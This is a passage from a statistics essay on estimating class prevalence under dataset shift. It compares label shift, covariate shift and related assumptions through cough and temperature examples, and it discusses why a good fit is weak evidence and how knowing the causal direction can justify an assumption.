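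The equations themselves provide very little check on label shift. If there are as many predicted categories as classes and the matrix is invertible, the equations have exactly one solution for any list μ. That solution reproduces the test predictions perfectly, and its prevalences always add up to 1, so the analyst cannot use the fit to measure how badly label shift is violated. The only possible sign of a violation is a negative prevalence. At a cough rate of 90%, for example, the solution is 117% ill and −17% well.

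Sampling error can also produce a negative entry. When everyone is ill and the true cough rate is 80%, a sample of 100 people will contain 82 or more coughers about a third of the time, and 82 coughers give an estimated prevalence of 103%. Lipton and colleagues expect negative weights for classes that are rare in the test data. Their algorithm replaces these weights with zero before retraining, because a negative weight would reward the classifier for making mistakes. This is reasonable for small sampling errors, but it also hides the only evidence against label shift that the equations can provide. At a cough rate of 90%, "well" gets a weight of zero, so the new classifier learns only from ill people.

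A real check of label shift requires more categories than classes. With m categories and k classes, the category shares contain m − 1 independent numbers. Fitting the prevalences uses k − 1 of them, which leaves m − k to test the assumption. The temperature example has three categories and two classes, so one number is left.

Merging categories removes the check. Suppose a classifier predicts "ill" for a raised or high temperature. It flags 30% of the well and 90% of the ill in training, and 60% of people in distribution B. The equations then give a prevalence of 50%. A second classifier that flags only high temperatures gives 20%. Neither estimate suggests a problem on its own, and only the disagreement between them shows that label shift is false. Running several different classifiers, or dividing one classifier's scores into more bands, is therefore more informative than using a single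 set of predictions.

In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues describe a more thorough version of this comparison. After estimating the weights, the analyst applies them to the labelled training cases and checks whether the reweighted features resemble the test features. A kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two cases, lets the analyst compare many aspects of the features at once. If label shift holds, any remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error would explain. The analyst has to compare more than the predictions used to estimate the weights, because the weights make those match automatically.

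### Comparing estimates across strata

Extra categories can also come from a recorded characteristic such as age. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* proposes dividing the training and test data into strata, estimating the prevalence in each stratum, and averaging the estimates, weighted by each stratum's share of the test data. If label shift holds for all the features together, it also holds within each stratum, so the weighted average should equal the estimate from the undivided data.

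Suppose that half of the ill and half of the well were young in the training data, and that half of the test population is young. The cough rates are as follows:

| | Young | Old | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, training | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Well, training | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Test population | 34% | 66% | 50% |
| Estimated prevalence | 30% | 90% | 50% |

The last column is the cough example. But averaging the estimates for young and old gives 60%, not 50%, so label shift cannot hold for cough and age together. This could happen if the illness has spread mainly among the old, while people of a given age and condition cough as often as before.

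The two totals can agree even when label shift does not hold. If the gap between the cough rates of the ill and the well were 60 percentage points in both age groups, the combined estimate in this example would be 50% however the coughs were divided between young and old. A more sensitive check is to compare the age mix of the ill. Label shift keeps the age mix within each class fixed, so half of the ill should still be young, but the estimates in the table imply that only a quarter are. Finer strata allow more such comparisons, but each stratum contains fewer cases, so the estimates become noisier.

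### A formal test and its blind spot

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turned the mixture condition into a statistical test, and knew of no earlier test of label shift. They first reduce the features to a single score, such as a classifier's estimated probability of illness. They therefore test the assumption that the score's distribution within each class has stayed the same, which is slightly weaker than label shift but enough for estimating prevalence.

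To run the test, the analyst mixes the two training score distributions at every prevalence from 0 to 1 and finds the mixture closest to the test scores. The remaining distance measures the misfit. To judge whether it is too large to be due to chance, the analyst simulates many datasets in which the assumption is true and computes the same distance for each.

Vaz and colleagues tried the test in four simulated settings. In one, the training scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for class 0 and on 2 for class 1. Class 1 makes up 20% of the training data and 60% of the test data. In the test data, the class 1 scores keep the same distribution, but the class 0 scores are centred on γ. Label shift holds only when γ = 0, and in that case the test wrongly rejected it about 5% of the time, as intended. The test's power, the chance of rejecting a false assumption, was high for most other values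 of γ but fell at some of them, even though label shift was false there too.

At γ = 2, both classes have the score distribution that class 1 had in training, so the test data look just like a population made up entirely of class 1. The mixture condition holds exactly, with an implied prevalence of 100%, although the true prevalence is 60%. A larger sample would not reveal the error. The same would happen in the cough example if smoke made well people cough as often as ill people. Then 80% of people would cough, and label shift would imply that everybody was ill. So the test can refute label shift but cannot prove it.

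### Detecting a shift and identifying its kind

Many tools described as tests for label shift assume that it holds and test whether prevalence has changed. Vaz and colleagues distinguish their own test from tests of this kind by Saerens and colleagues and by Lipton and colleagues. Lipton and colleagues' detector compares a classifier's predictions on training and test data. They prove that, if label shift holds and the classifier's confusion matrix is invertible, the distribution of predictions changes if and only if prevalence does.

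Without label shift, the result can fail in both directions. The detector responds identically to the two tables in the cough example because their cough rates are the same. It would also detect a shift if smoke made more people cough while prevalence stayed at 10%. Conversely, if prevalence tripled to 30% while a new medicine halved the cough rate among the ill to 40%, the overall cough rate would be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.26, the same as in training, and the detector would find nothing.

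Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, examined how detectors respond to different changes in two sets of images, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs. Their tests asked only whether the training and test features had the same distribution. The best overall method was a version of Lipton and colleagues' detector that uses the classifier's probabilities for each class. These are some of its detection rates, averaged over both datasets:

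| Change to the test images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Altering images to fool a classifier | 43% | 83% | 90% |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Heavy noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Light noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

Only the first row is a label shift, and the detector designed for label shift found it less often than most of the other shifts. An alarm from this detector is therefore poor evidence that a label shift has occurred. The result does not show that label shifts are always harder to detect, since removing images from one class out of ten affects only a small part of the data. The detector's response to many kinds of shift is an advantage for monitoring, which is partly why Rabanser and colleagues recommend the method.

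Rabanser and colleagues also found an unexpected shift between the standard training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as samples from the same distribution. Many of the most unusual images were sixes. When they compared the sixes in the two sets, the training sixes leaned slightly to the right, while the test sixes were more open and centred. The appearance of a class had changed, which violates the label shift assumption. But they could make this comparison only because the test digits had labels. The change also did not reduce the classifier's accuracy, so detecting a shift does not show that a correction is needed.

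Recent methods have the same limitation. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) describes a test in which an imaginary gambler bets against a hypothesis, such as "prevalence is still 10%". The bets are fair if the hypothesis is true, so a large profit is evidence against it. The gambler fits a model to a small labelled batch, then bets on its predictions for a larger unlabelled one. The chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit even if the predictions are inaccurate and the analyst checks the results repeatedly.

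That guarantee depends on what the analyst assumes. Tenzer and colleagues explain that a change in the features could come from a change in prevalence or in the class-conditional distributions. If the class-conditional distributions are fixed, winning bets are evidence that prevalence has changed. If the analyst instead assumes that the feature distribution is fixed, the same calculation tests whether the posterior has changed. In the smoke example, where prevalence stays at 10% but more people cough, the gambler could make a large profit, and an analyst who made the first assumption would wrongly conclude that prevalence had changed.

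### When label shift fails

Features can refute label shift but not covariate shift. Refuting label shift does not establish covariate shift, because both assumptions may be false. In the age example, the undivided data gave a prevalence of 50% and the strata gave 60%, while covariate shift gives 16%. If the illness has spread mainly among the old, with cough rates unchanged at each age, the true figure is 60%, and switching from label shift to covariate shift makes the estimate much worse.

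*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) introduces one such shift, "sparse joint shift", in which the joint distribution of the classes and a few features changes, but the distribution of the other features given the class and those few features stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) considers a similar case in which the rate of disease at each age changes, but the severity of symptoms still depends on age and disease in the same way.

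The two original assumptions can also fail because both kinds of change happen in succession. Tasche notes that a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse, produces a factorizable joint shift, in which the test distribution equals the training distribution multiplied by one factor for the features and another for the class. Distribution B in the temperature example could arise in this way. Suppose an outbreak first raises prevalence from 10% to 50%, without changing the temperatures typical of the ill and the well. The chance of illness becomes 12.5% at a normal temperature, 60% at a raised one and 86% at a high one. A clinic then selects people by temperature until 40% are normal, 40% raised and 20% high. The prevalence among them is

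0.4 × 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.857 = 0.46.

Covariate shift alone gave a prevalence of 14% for these features. A milder or more severe outbreak followed by the same kind of selection would also produce distribution B, with a different prevalence each time. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* explains that, with two classes, a factorizable joint shift can produce any observed test features at any prevalence strictly between 0 and 1.

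## Why a good fit is weak evidence for an assumption

When the test features do not refute an assumption, how much this supports the assumption depends on how easily they could have refuted it.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

The word "consistent" can describe three different properties here, and none of them means "true":

- An assumption is free of contradiction if some pair of training and test distributions satisfies it.
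- An assumption fits the data if one of those pairs has the training distribution and the test features that the analyst observed.
- An estimator converges if, whenever the assumption holds, its estimates approach the true value as the samples grow.

In the cough example, label shift and covariate shift have all three properties. Both are internally consistent and fit a cough rate of 50%, and each has an estimator that converges if the assumption is true. But prevalence is 50% under one and 16.7% under the other, so at least one assumption is false even though it has all three properties.

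Convergence is the easiest of the three to mistake for support, because the estimates settle as the sample grows. With 10,000 unlabelled people and the training rates known exactly, the 95% confidence interval for prevalence is 48.4% to 51.6% under label shift and 16.5% to 17.0% under covariate shift. The covariate shift interval is about six times narrower because that estimate depends less on the observed cough rate, so its narrowness is not evidence that covariate shift holds. Both intervals account only for sampling error, so if an assumption is wrong, more data will narrow its interval around an incorrect prevalence.

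*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* explains that the label shift and covariate shift assumptions each narrow down the possible test distributions before anyone collects a test label. A convergence theorem assumes that the true distribution is in that narrower set, so it cannot also be evidence for that assumption.

### An assumption that fits every prevalence

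Factorizable joint shift seems to offer a way to avoid choosing between the two assumptions, since it includes both. Under it,

Q(x,y) = P(x,y) · u(x) · v(y),

where u depends only on the features and v only on the class. If v is constant, this is covariate shift. If u is constant, it is label shift.

With one yes-or-no feature and two classes, factorizable joint shift preserves a single number, the odds ratio. In the training data, the odds of illness are 4:9 for people who cough and 1:36 for people who do not, so the odds ratio is 16. It can also be computed from the four cells of the table:

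(0.08 × 0.72) / (0.02 × 0.18) = 16.

The factor for coughing multiplies one cell above the line and one below it, and so does the factor for illness. Both cancel, leaving 16. The label shift and covariate shift tables found earlier have this odds ratio too, but so do many others. Suppose that 30% of people are ill. The only table with that prevalence, a cough rate of 50% and an odds ratio of 16 is:

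| Test data at 30% prevalence | Cough | No cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 0.267 | 0.033 | 0.300 |
| Well | 0.233 | 0.467 | 0.700 |
| Total | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

This table fits the observed features exactly as well as the two earlier solutions, and it could plausibly have arisen in two steps. An outbreak raises prevalence from 10% to 22%, which raises the cough rate to 33%. A survey then over-recruits people who cough, so that they make up half of the participants and 30% of the participants are ill. Reversing the steps gives the same table. The survey would first raise prevalence among participants to 14%, and the outbreak would then raise it to 30%.

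The same calculation works at any other prevalence:

| Prevalence | Chance of illness with a cough | Chance of illness without a cough |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 1.4% |
| 16.7% (covariate shift) | 31% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 53% | 6.7% |
| 50% (label shift) | 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% |

There is always a solution because the odds ratio rises continuously from zero towards infinity as we move people into the "ill with a cough" cell and adjust the other cells to keep the cough rate and prevalence fixed. It therefore passes 16 exactly once.

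*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022) proves that, for two classes and any number of features, a solution exists at every prevalence strictly between 0 and 1, provided no feature value determines the class with certainty. If features and class are related in the training data, each prevalence also corresponds to exactly one factorizable joint shift. For three or more classes, the paper derives the equations a solution must satisfy but gives no general condition for one to exist.

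Factorizable joint shift still restricts the test distribution. If smoke made only well people cough more, the odds ratio would fall below 16 and the assumption would be false. However, we could not detect this from the features alone, because some factorizable joint shift would match them anyway. A perfect fit is therefore guaranteed whether or not the assumption is true, so it is no evidence for the assumption.

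The researchers who introduced factorizable joint shift also proposed a method for estimating it, called joint importance aligning. Tasche notes that, without test labels, the method tended to return covariate shift, apparently because its objective already used the training posterior. The researchers suggested dividing the features into coarser categories to prevent this. Coarser categories can change the method's answer, but they add no information about the test classes.

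In January 2026, Tasche extended the theory from categories to other outcomes, including numerical ones such as a patient's blood pressure. The paper shows that any factorizable joint shift can still be split into a label shift followed by a covariate shift, which makes this kind of shift more plausible as a description of real events. But when only the test features are known, Tasche expects more than one solution, and perhaps many, unless the analyst adds a further constraint.

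### When an algorithm converges on a false assumption

The same paper examines Saerens and colleagues' iterative method for estimating prevalence under label shift. Tasche proves that no iteration moves the feature distribution implied by label shift further from the observed one, but this does not imply that the two ever match.

Label shift cannot fit distribution B in the temperature example, which has 40% normal, 40% raised and 20% high temperatures, but the method still produces an estimate. Starting from the training prevalence of 10%, it gives 14% after one pass and eventually settles at 38%. At that prevalence, label shift implies temperature shares of 47%, 24% and 29%. A program that stops when the improvement becomes small will report 38% without any warning, because it checks how much the fit improves between passes, not how far the implied shares remain from the observed ones.

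Tasche points out that the method's output has another interpretation. The analyst can keep the prevalence of 38% and multiply each temperature's share by the same factor in every class: 0.85 for normal, 1.68 for raised and 0.69 for high. The result matches distribution B exactly. This change is a factorizable joint shift with the added constraint that the adjusted shares add up to 100% within each class.

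In *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, Lang and Liu (2025) build a classifier on this constrained version, which they call general conditional shift. They argue that label shift is too strict because the symptoms of a known disease can change, as they did after the Covid-19 pandemic. They prove that general conditional shift identifies the test distribution if every class is present and no class's training feature distribution is a combination of the others. Their classifier's error approaches the lowest possible error about as fast as any method can guarantee.

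These theorems assume that general conditional shift holds. The pandemic example is a reason to let symptoms change, but it does not show that a symptom's frequency changes by the same factor in every class. If raised temperatures became twice as common among the well and no more common among the ill, the assumption would be false. In the temperature example, the assumption would give 38% as the only possible prevalence for distribution B, although the outbreak and selection described earlier produced the same features with 46% of people ill.

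### Identifiable within a family

Sparse joint shift assumes that the class and a few features change together, while the other features depend on them as before. It often determines a unique answer, so it avoids the main defect of factorizable joint shift. For instance, if only illness and age changed, the analyst can apply the label shift equations to each age group separately.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* expresses the condition for a unique solution using a matrix like the one in black box shift estimation. Within each group defined by the features that may have shifted, the remaining features must distinguish the classes well enough for the equations to have a single solution. According to the paper, this is likely for any reasonably accurate classifier. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) examines when the condition fails, such as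 when the shifted features already contain all the information about the class. If age alone determined the chance of illness and coughing added nothing, cough rates could not show how illness had changed at each age.

A unique solution within one family does not prevent other families from having unique solutions of their own. Take the same training cough rates by age as before: 90% of the young and 70% of the old among the ill, and 10% and 30% among the well, with half of each class young. Now suppose that half of the test population is young, and that 45% of the young and 55% of the old cough. Label shift does not fit, but three other assumptions do:

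| What stays the same as in training | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Cough rates for each combination of age and class | 53% |
| Age mix for each combination of coughing and class | 34% |
| Chance of illness for each combination of age and coughing | 18% |

Sparse joint shift gives both the 53% and 34% estimates, one by assuming that age shifted and the other by assuming that coughing did. Covariate shift gives the 18% estimate. All three assumptions match the observed features exactly, and each gives only one prevalence.

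With more features, one can sometimes identify which of them shifted. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* proves that the test features determine the whole test distribution if enough information about the class remains after removing every feature that shifted under either of two competing explanations. With only age and coughing, removing both leaves no features to provide that information. The theorem also compares the true distribution only with others produced by sparse joint shift, so it can show which features shifted only if we already assume that few did.

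In the paper's experiments on real datasets with natural shifts, its method reduced the error in estimating a classifier's performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. The researchers could measure this because the datasets had test labels. This result is a reason to try the method on similar data, whereas the theorem would be valid even if sparse joint shift never occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* describes finding the features that make sparse joint shift hold as an open problem when theory does not suggest them.

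Choosing between sparse joint shift with age and covariate shift is unnecessary if the features show that cough rates at each age are the same as in training and only the age mix has changed. Both assumptions then imply that the illness rate at each age has stayed the same, so they give the same prevalence estimate, though that estimate could still be wrong.

### Test labels as missing data

The cough example illustrates the parallel between covariate shift and values missing at random. We can combine 1,000 labelled training cases with 1,000 unlabelled test cases and treat the test labels as missing values.

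Under covariate shift, the chance that a case has a label depends only on whether the person coughs, so the labels are missing at random. The chance is 34% for people who cough and 60% for those who don't. Under label shift, the chance depends on the class, which is the very value that may be missing, so the labels are missing not at random. The chance is 17% for people who are ill and 64% for those who are well.

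Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that observed data cannot settle which kind of missingness is present. Their construction has four steps:

1. Fit any model in which values are missing not at random.
2. Split the fitted model into a part describing the observed values and the pattern of missing ones, and a part predicting the missing values from the observed ones.
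3. Keep the first part and replace the predictions with those that missingness at random would require.
4. Compare the fit of the two models to the observed data. It is identical, since the step that changed concerns only values that nobody observed.

In the cough example, the construction starts with the label shift table and keeps the 500 people who cough and the 500 who do not. It then divides each group into ill and well in the same proportions as in the labelled data. The result is the covariate shift table, in which 154 of the 500 who cough are ill, as are 14 of the other 500. Starting from any other explanation of the same cough rate, such as wildfire smoke, gives the same table.

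The theorem works in one direction only, since a covariate shift need not have a label shift counterpart, as the 90% cough rate showed.

Molenberghs and colleagues add that a test of missingness at random against a specific alternative is valid only if that alternative is correct. Analysts can compare models within a family they already trust, but they cannot use the data to decide whether to trust the family. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study a case where labels are also missing in the training data, because hospitals record some outcomes only for patients they chose to test. They assume that these choices depended only on recorded features and that covariate shift holds between hospitals. They acknowledge that neither assumption can be tested directly with the observable data, so they examine how their estimates change when the assumptions fail.

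Knowing why the labels are missing can justify an assumption that a good fit cannot. If a survey selected people based only on their cough, covariate shift follows from the design. Tasche notes that, for this reason, covariate shift is the only reasonable assumption in some applications.

A survey from Slovenia shows how much the choice can matter. About four weeks before the country's plebiscite on independence, 2,074 people answered questions about whether they supported independence and whether they would vote. Many said they did not know, and Molenberghs and colleagues treated those answers as missing. They wanted to estimate the share who would attend and vote yes, since staying home counted as a no.

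Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%. Four of the models reproduced the observed answers perfectly but filled in the missing ones very differently. Those four have the same missing-at-random counterpart, which gives 89.2%. A simple model in which missingness was unrelated to any answer also gave 89.2%, despite fitting the observed answers poorly.

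Molenberghs and colleagues take the closeness of these figures as evidence that missingness at random is a sensible main assumption. It was sensible for this survey, but the evidence for that is the plebiscite result, not the models' fit. This is also only one survey, and in another, people might be more likely to hide one answer than another.

### When a good fit does count

A good fit can still be persuasive evidence for a theory. *How persuasive is a good fit?* (Roberts and Pashler, 2000) criticises psychologists for treating a close fit as support for a theory, but it also explains what would make a fit persuasive. A reader needs to know what the theory cannot fit, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, and how likely other outcomes were. Roberts and Pashler's *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)* accepts Kepler's work as an example of good practice because it was clear how the data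 might have contradicted the theory. *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior* (Vanpaemel, 2020) describes a theory that fits under such conditions as having survived a strong test.

Label shift can pass such a test in the temperature example, where the feature distributions it allows form a line inside the triangle of those allowed by covariate shift. If the test feature distribution lies on that line, it matches a specific prediction of label shift, while under covariate shift the match would be a coincidence.

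A likelihood ratio measures the strength of this argument. It divides the probability of the observed features under label shift by their probability under covariate shift. Earlier, the same comparison between the two completed cough tables gave a ratio of 1 for every sample. The new ratio uses the probabilities from before anyone saw the features, when the analyst did not yet know which table each assumption would lead to.

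Neither assumption gives this probability by itself. Label shift does not specify how likely each prevalence is, and covariate shift does not specify how likely each feature distribution is. The analyst has to supply both. Suppose that every prevalence is equally likely under label shift, and that every temperature distribution is equally likely under covariate shift. The sample then matches distribution A exactly, with 40% normal, 25% raised and 35% high temperatures. The middle column below gives the approximate likelihood ratio:

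| People in the sample | Under covariate shift, any distribution was equally likely | Under covariate shift, distribution A was expected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 to 1 for label shift | 5 to 1 for covariate shift |
| 1,000 | 26 to 1 for label shift | 16 to 1 for covariate shift |
| 10,000 | 83 to 1 for label shift | 51 to 1 for covariate shift |

The ratio in the middle column grows with the sample size because sampling error around the line shrinks, which makes a chance match less likely. A match in a sample of 1,000 would be fairly strong evidence for label shift.

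The last column uses the same data but a different expectation. Suppose the clinic had planned to recruit people in exactly the proportions of distribution A. Under covariate shift, the analyst should then expect to see those proportions. Under label shift, they require the prevalence to be close to 50%, when it could have been anything. The evidence now favours covariate shift, and a larger sample strengthens it. An implied prevalence of 50% would also count against label shift if an outbreak was very unlikely to affect more than a fifth of the population.

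The argument is much weaker when label shift can fit nearly any data. In the cough example, label shift can produce any cough rate from 20% to 80%. If all prevalences are equally likely under label shift and all cough rates are equally likely under covariate shift, a cough rate of 50% favours label shift by only 1.67 to 1, and collecting more unlabelled cases does not increase this ratio. If 98% of the ill and 2% of the well coughed, label shift could produce almost any cough rate, and the ratio would fall to 1.04 to 1.

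The same problem affects black box shift estimation when the classifier has as many outputs as there are classes. An accurate classifier makes the prevalence estimate precise, but it also makes nearly any shares of predicted classes in the test data consistent with label shift, so a good fit is uninformative about whether label shift holds.

Even a high likelihood ratio supports label shift only over the alternative used in the calculation. Distribution A could also arise if prevalence stayed at 10% and another 40% of the population had a different infection that produced the same temperatures. Half of the population would then have temperatures typical of the illness, as they would if an outbreak raised its prevalence to 50%, but both label shift and covariate shift would be false. This explanation confines the features to the same thin line as label shift, so the likelihood ratio between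 the two can be 1.

### Underdetermination

Philosophers of science call this difficulty underdetermination. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses "contrastive underdetermination" for the possibility that the evidence confirming one theory confirms other theories equally well. The two cough tables are a small, exact example, although in their case ordinary evidence, a diagnosis for each person in the test data, would show which table was right.

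Karl Popper criticised Freudian psychoanalysis and Marx's theory of history because he thought they could explain any conceivable outcome, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* describes. Factorizable joint shift has a similar weakness when only unlabelled features are available to test it, although labelled test cases could refute it.

*Underdetermination Thesis, Duhem-Quine Thesis* separates the claim that evidence cannot prove a theory from the stronger claim that it cannot make the theory probable. Unlabelled features cannot prove label shift, but the likelihood-ratio argument shows that they can sometimes make it more probable. How probable it becomes also depends on how probable it was before seeing the features. If label shift and covariate shift are the only candidates and label shift starts with a 10% probability, a likelihood ratio of 1.67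 in its favour raises that to 16%, while a ratio of 26 raises it to 74%. The initial 10% must come from something other than the fit, such as knowledge of whether the features cause the class or the class causes the features.

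## How causal direction gives a reason to choose

Doctors don't need test labels to know that illness causes coughs. This causal knowledge can make one assumption more plausible than the other before anyone examines the test features. An early version of the argument arose from a dispute about how to evaluate classifiers.

### A dispute about ROC curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how well a classifier separates two classes. It plots the true positive rate (for example, the share of ill people the classifier flags) against the false positive rate (the share of well people it flags) at every threshold. Each rate is calculated within one class, so many researchers expected the curve to stay the same when prevalence changed. It does if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, as label shift requires.

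Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, described this expectation as unreasonable when the features cause the class, or when a class contains subgroups whose shares can change at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, retell Webb and Ting's example of the first situation, in which a golfer plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments.

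Suppose that half of all days are pleasant, that the golfer is free on half of all days whatever the weather, and that a classifier predicts golf on every pleasant day. The golfer plays on the 25% of days that are both pleasant and free, and the classifier wrongly predicts golf on a third of the days without golf, which is its false positive rate. If the weather improves so that 80% of days are pleasant, the golfer plays on 40% of days and the false positive rate doubles to two thirds. The chance of golf on a pleasant day is still 50%, so covariate shift holds, but label shift does not, because it would have kept the false positive rate constant.

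Fawcett and Flach agree that the true and false positive rates are unlikely to stay the same in such cases, which they call X → Y domains. But they point out that there are also Y → X domains, in which the class produces the features. When an infection spreads, more people have symptoms, but unless the organism mutates, infected people have the same symptoms as before. They also give the example of a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with a heated vapour. When a heating element runs too cool, the coating comes out uneven and the tube gives abnormal test readings. As the elements age, they run too cool more often, so defective tubes become more common, but defective tubes give the same kind of readings as before. In both examples, the true and false positive rates stay the same when prevalence changes.

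They also accept the point about subgroups. Fraud on a mobile phone account changes how the account is used, so the class causes the features. But legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies. If one group grows faster than the others, the typical legitimate account changes even if nobody's behaviour does. So the two sides largely agree about when the rates stay the same, but differ over how much this matters. Fawcett and Flach think it impossible to say which kind of domain is more common in machine learning.

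### Causal and anticausal prediction

Storkey's 2009 chapter on dataset shift draws covariate shift and label shift as causal diagrams. In covariate shift, an arrow runs from the features to the class, and the change between training and test data acts on the features. In label shift, the arrow runs from the class to the features, and the change acts on the class. In both diagrams, the arrow stands for a process that works the same way in training and test.

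In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) called predicting an effect from its cause causal prediction, and predicting a cause from its effect anticausal prediction. They consider anticausal prediction ubiquitous in machine learning. When someone writes a 7, for instance, the intention to write that digit causes the image, and the classifier infers the digit from the image. Their example of causal prediction is a program that predicts from a DNA sequence how a cell will splice the resulting RNA. Sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery has changed little during evolution, so what the program learns from one species may carry over to another.

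The direction of the arrow and the place where the change acts are separate facts, and together they determine the kind of shift:

| | Change acts on the cause | Change acts on the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Features cause the class | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
| Class causes the features | Label shift | Concept shift |

Many later works shorten this to a rule about causal direction. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) presents the two assumptions as following naturally from a causal or an anticausal view of the data. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends label shift for predicting diagnoses from symptoms "because diseases cause symptoms". The rule covers only the left-hand column of the table and leaves out the reasons for thinking a problem belongs there.

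### The argument in four premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The analyst knows whether the features cause the class or the class causes the features.
2. The mechanism is independent of the distribution of the cause, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.
3. Whatever changed between training and test acted on the cause and left the mechanism alone.
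4. No hidden common cause or selection of cases intervenes, so P(effect|cause) describes the mechanism and nothing else.

It follows that Q(effect|cause) = P(effect|cause), and therefore

Q(cause, effect) = Q(cause) · P(effect|cause).

If the features cause the class, the joint test distribution is Q(X) · P(Y|X), which is covariate shift. If the class causes the features, it is Q(Y) · P(X|Y), which is label shift.

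Independence of mechanisms makes it reasonable to assume by default that a mechanism is unchanged, though the principle does not appear in the algebra. Schölkopf and colleagues reason that when the distribution of the cause changes, there is "no reason to assume" that the mechanism has changed too, and conclude that it has not. This conclusion is a presumption, because having no reason to expect a change is not itself a reason to think the mechanism stayed the same. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) makes the more careful claim that, without further evidence, it will often be reasonable to assume that the mechanism stayed the same.

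The analyst relies more on the presumption in anticausal prediction, where the class causes the features. The unlabelled test data then show a change in the effect, which could come from the cause or from the mechanism, and the analyst needs the presumption to choose between them. When the features are the cause, the data show directly that the distribution of the cause has changed. That change is enough to explain the new features, so the analyst only has to assume that the mechanism did not change as well.

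Schölkopf and colleagues treat the two situations differently for this reason. They derive label shift for an analyst who has a new sample of classes, whereas an analyst who has only new features must first decide whether P(Y) or P(X|Y) changed. They sketch some ways of deciding this for numerical variables, assuming that the effect is a function of the cause plus random noise. These methods don't work when the feature is a yes-or-no cough. A cough rate of 50% could mean that half the population is ill, or that prevalence is still 10% and smoke has raised the cough rate among the well from 20% to 47%.

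### What supports each premise

Researchers usually infer the direction of causation from subject knowledge or the order of events. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives some simple constraints: events do not influence their own past, treatments influence health outcomes, and other variables do not cause a person's age. The direction is an empirical matter, but in many applications researchers settled it long ago by other means. Labelled training data help much less because, with two variables, X → Y, Y → X and a common cause of both can all produce the same joint distribution. Telling them apart takes further assumptions or other data.

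Independence of mechanisms is a general hypothesis about the world. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen distinguish two parts of it: changing the distribution of the cause does not change the mechanism (influence), and knowing that distribution reveals nothing about the mechanism (information). Their example is the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different mixes of altitudes, but the physics that makes high places colder is the same, so the expected temperature at a given altitude should be similar in both. The expected altitude at a given temperature may differ, because it also depends on how many stations each country has at each height.

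*Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1944 assumed that one equation in a causal model could change while the others stayed the same. The paper also illustrates the idea with the Beuchet chair, a visual illusion in which two separate objects look like a single chair from one special position. The illusion works because people assume that their viewpoint is independent of how the objects are arranged, so they don't expect separate pieces to line up by accident. That assumption is nearly always correct, but it fails here because the objects were deliberately built to line up from that position.

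Philosophers disagree about how closely statistical independence is connected to causal direction. Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, applies independence and invariance assumptions to old puzzles about causal direction, such as why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow and not the reverse. A reply, *Running up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, argues that any link between independence and causal direction is contingent. An analyst can accept that reply and still use the four premises, which require the link to hold only in the application at hand. But the analyst then has to check independence case by case. For example, if an outbreak fills a clinic and patients wait longer, they may have worse symptoms by the time they are seen, in which case prevalence has affected the mechanism.

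Whether the change acted on the cause depends on the particular event. Laboratory reports of an outbreak would support that claim in the cough example, and maintenance records would support it in the tube factory. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen also describe the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few mechanisms rather than all of them at once. The hypothesis does not identify which mechanism changed.

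Whether a dataset is free of hidden causes and selection depends on how cases entered it, which a study's design documents may describe. Selecting people by their cough produces a covariate shift even though illness still causes coughs. Storkey's chapter already included such cases, where both the distribution of the cause and P(effect|cause) change.

### Counting the changes in the cough example

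If illness causes coughs, three numbers describe the process: the prevalence, the cough rate among the ill and the cough rate among the well. The two tables worked out earlier for a test population in which half the people cough require different changes to these numbers:

| | Training | Test, label shift | Test, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are ill | 10% | 50% | 16.7% |
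| Cough rate among the ill | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| Cough rate among the well | 20% | 20% | 42% |

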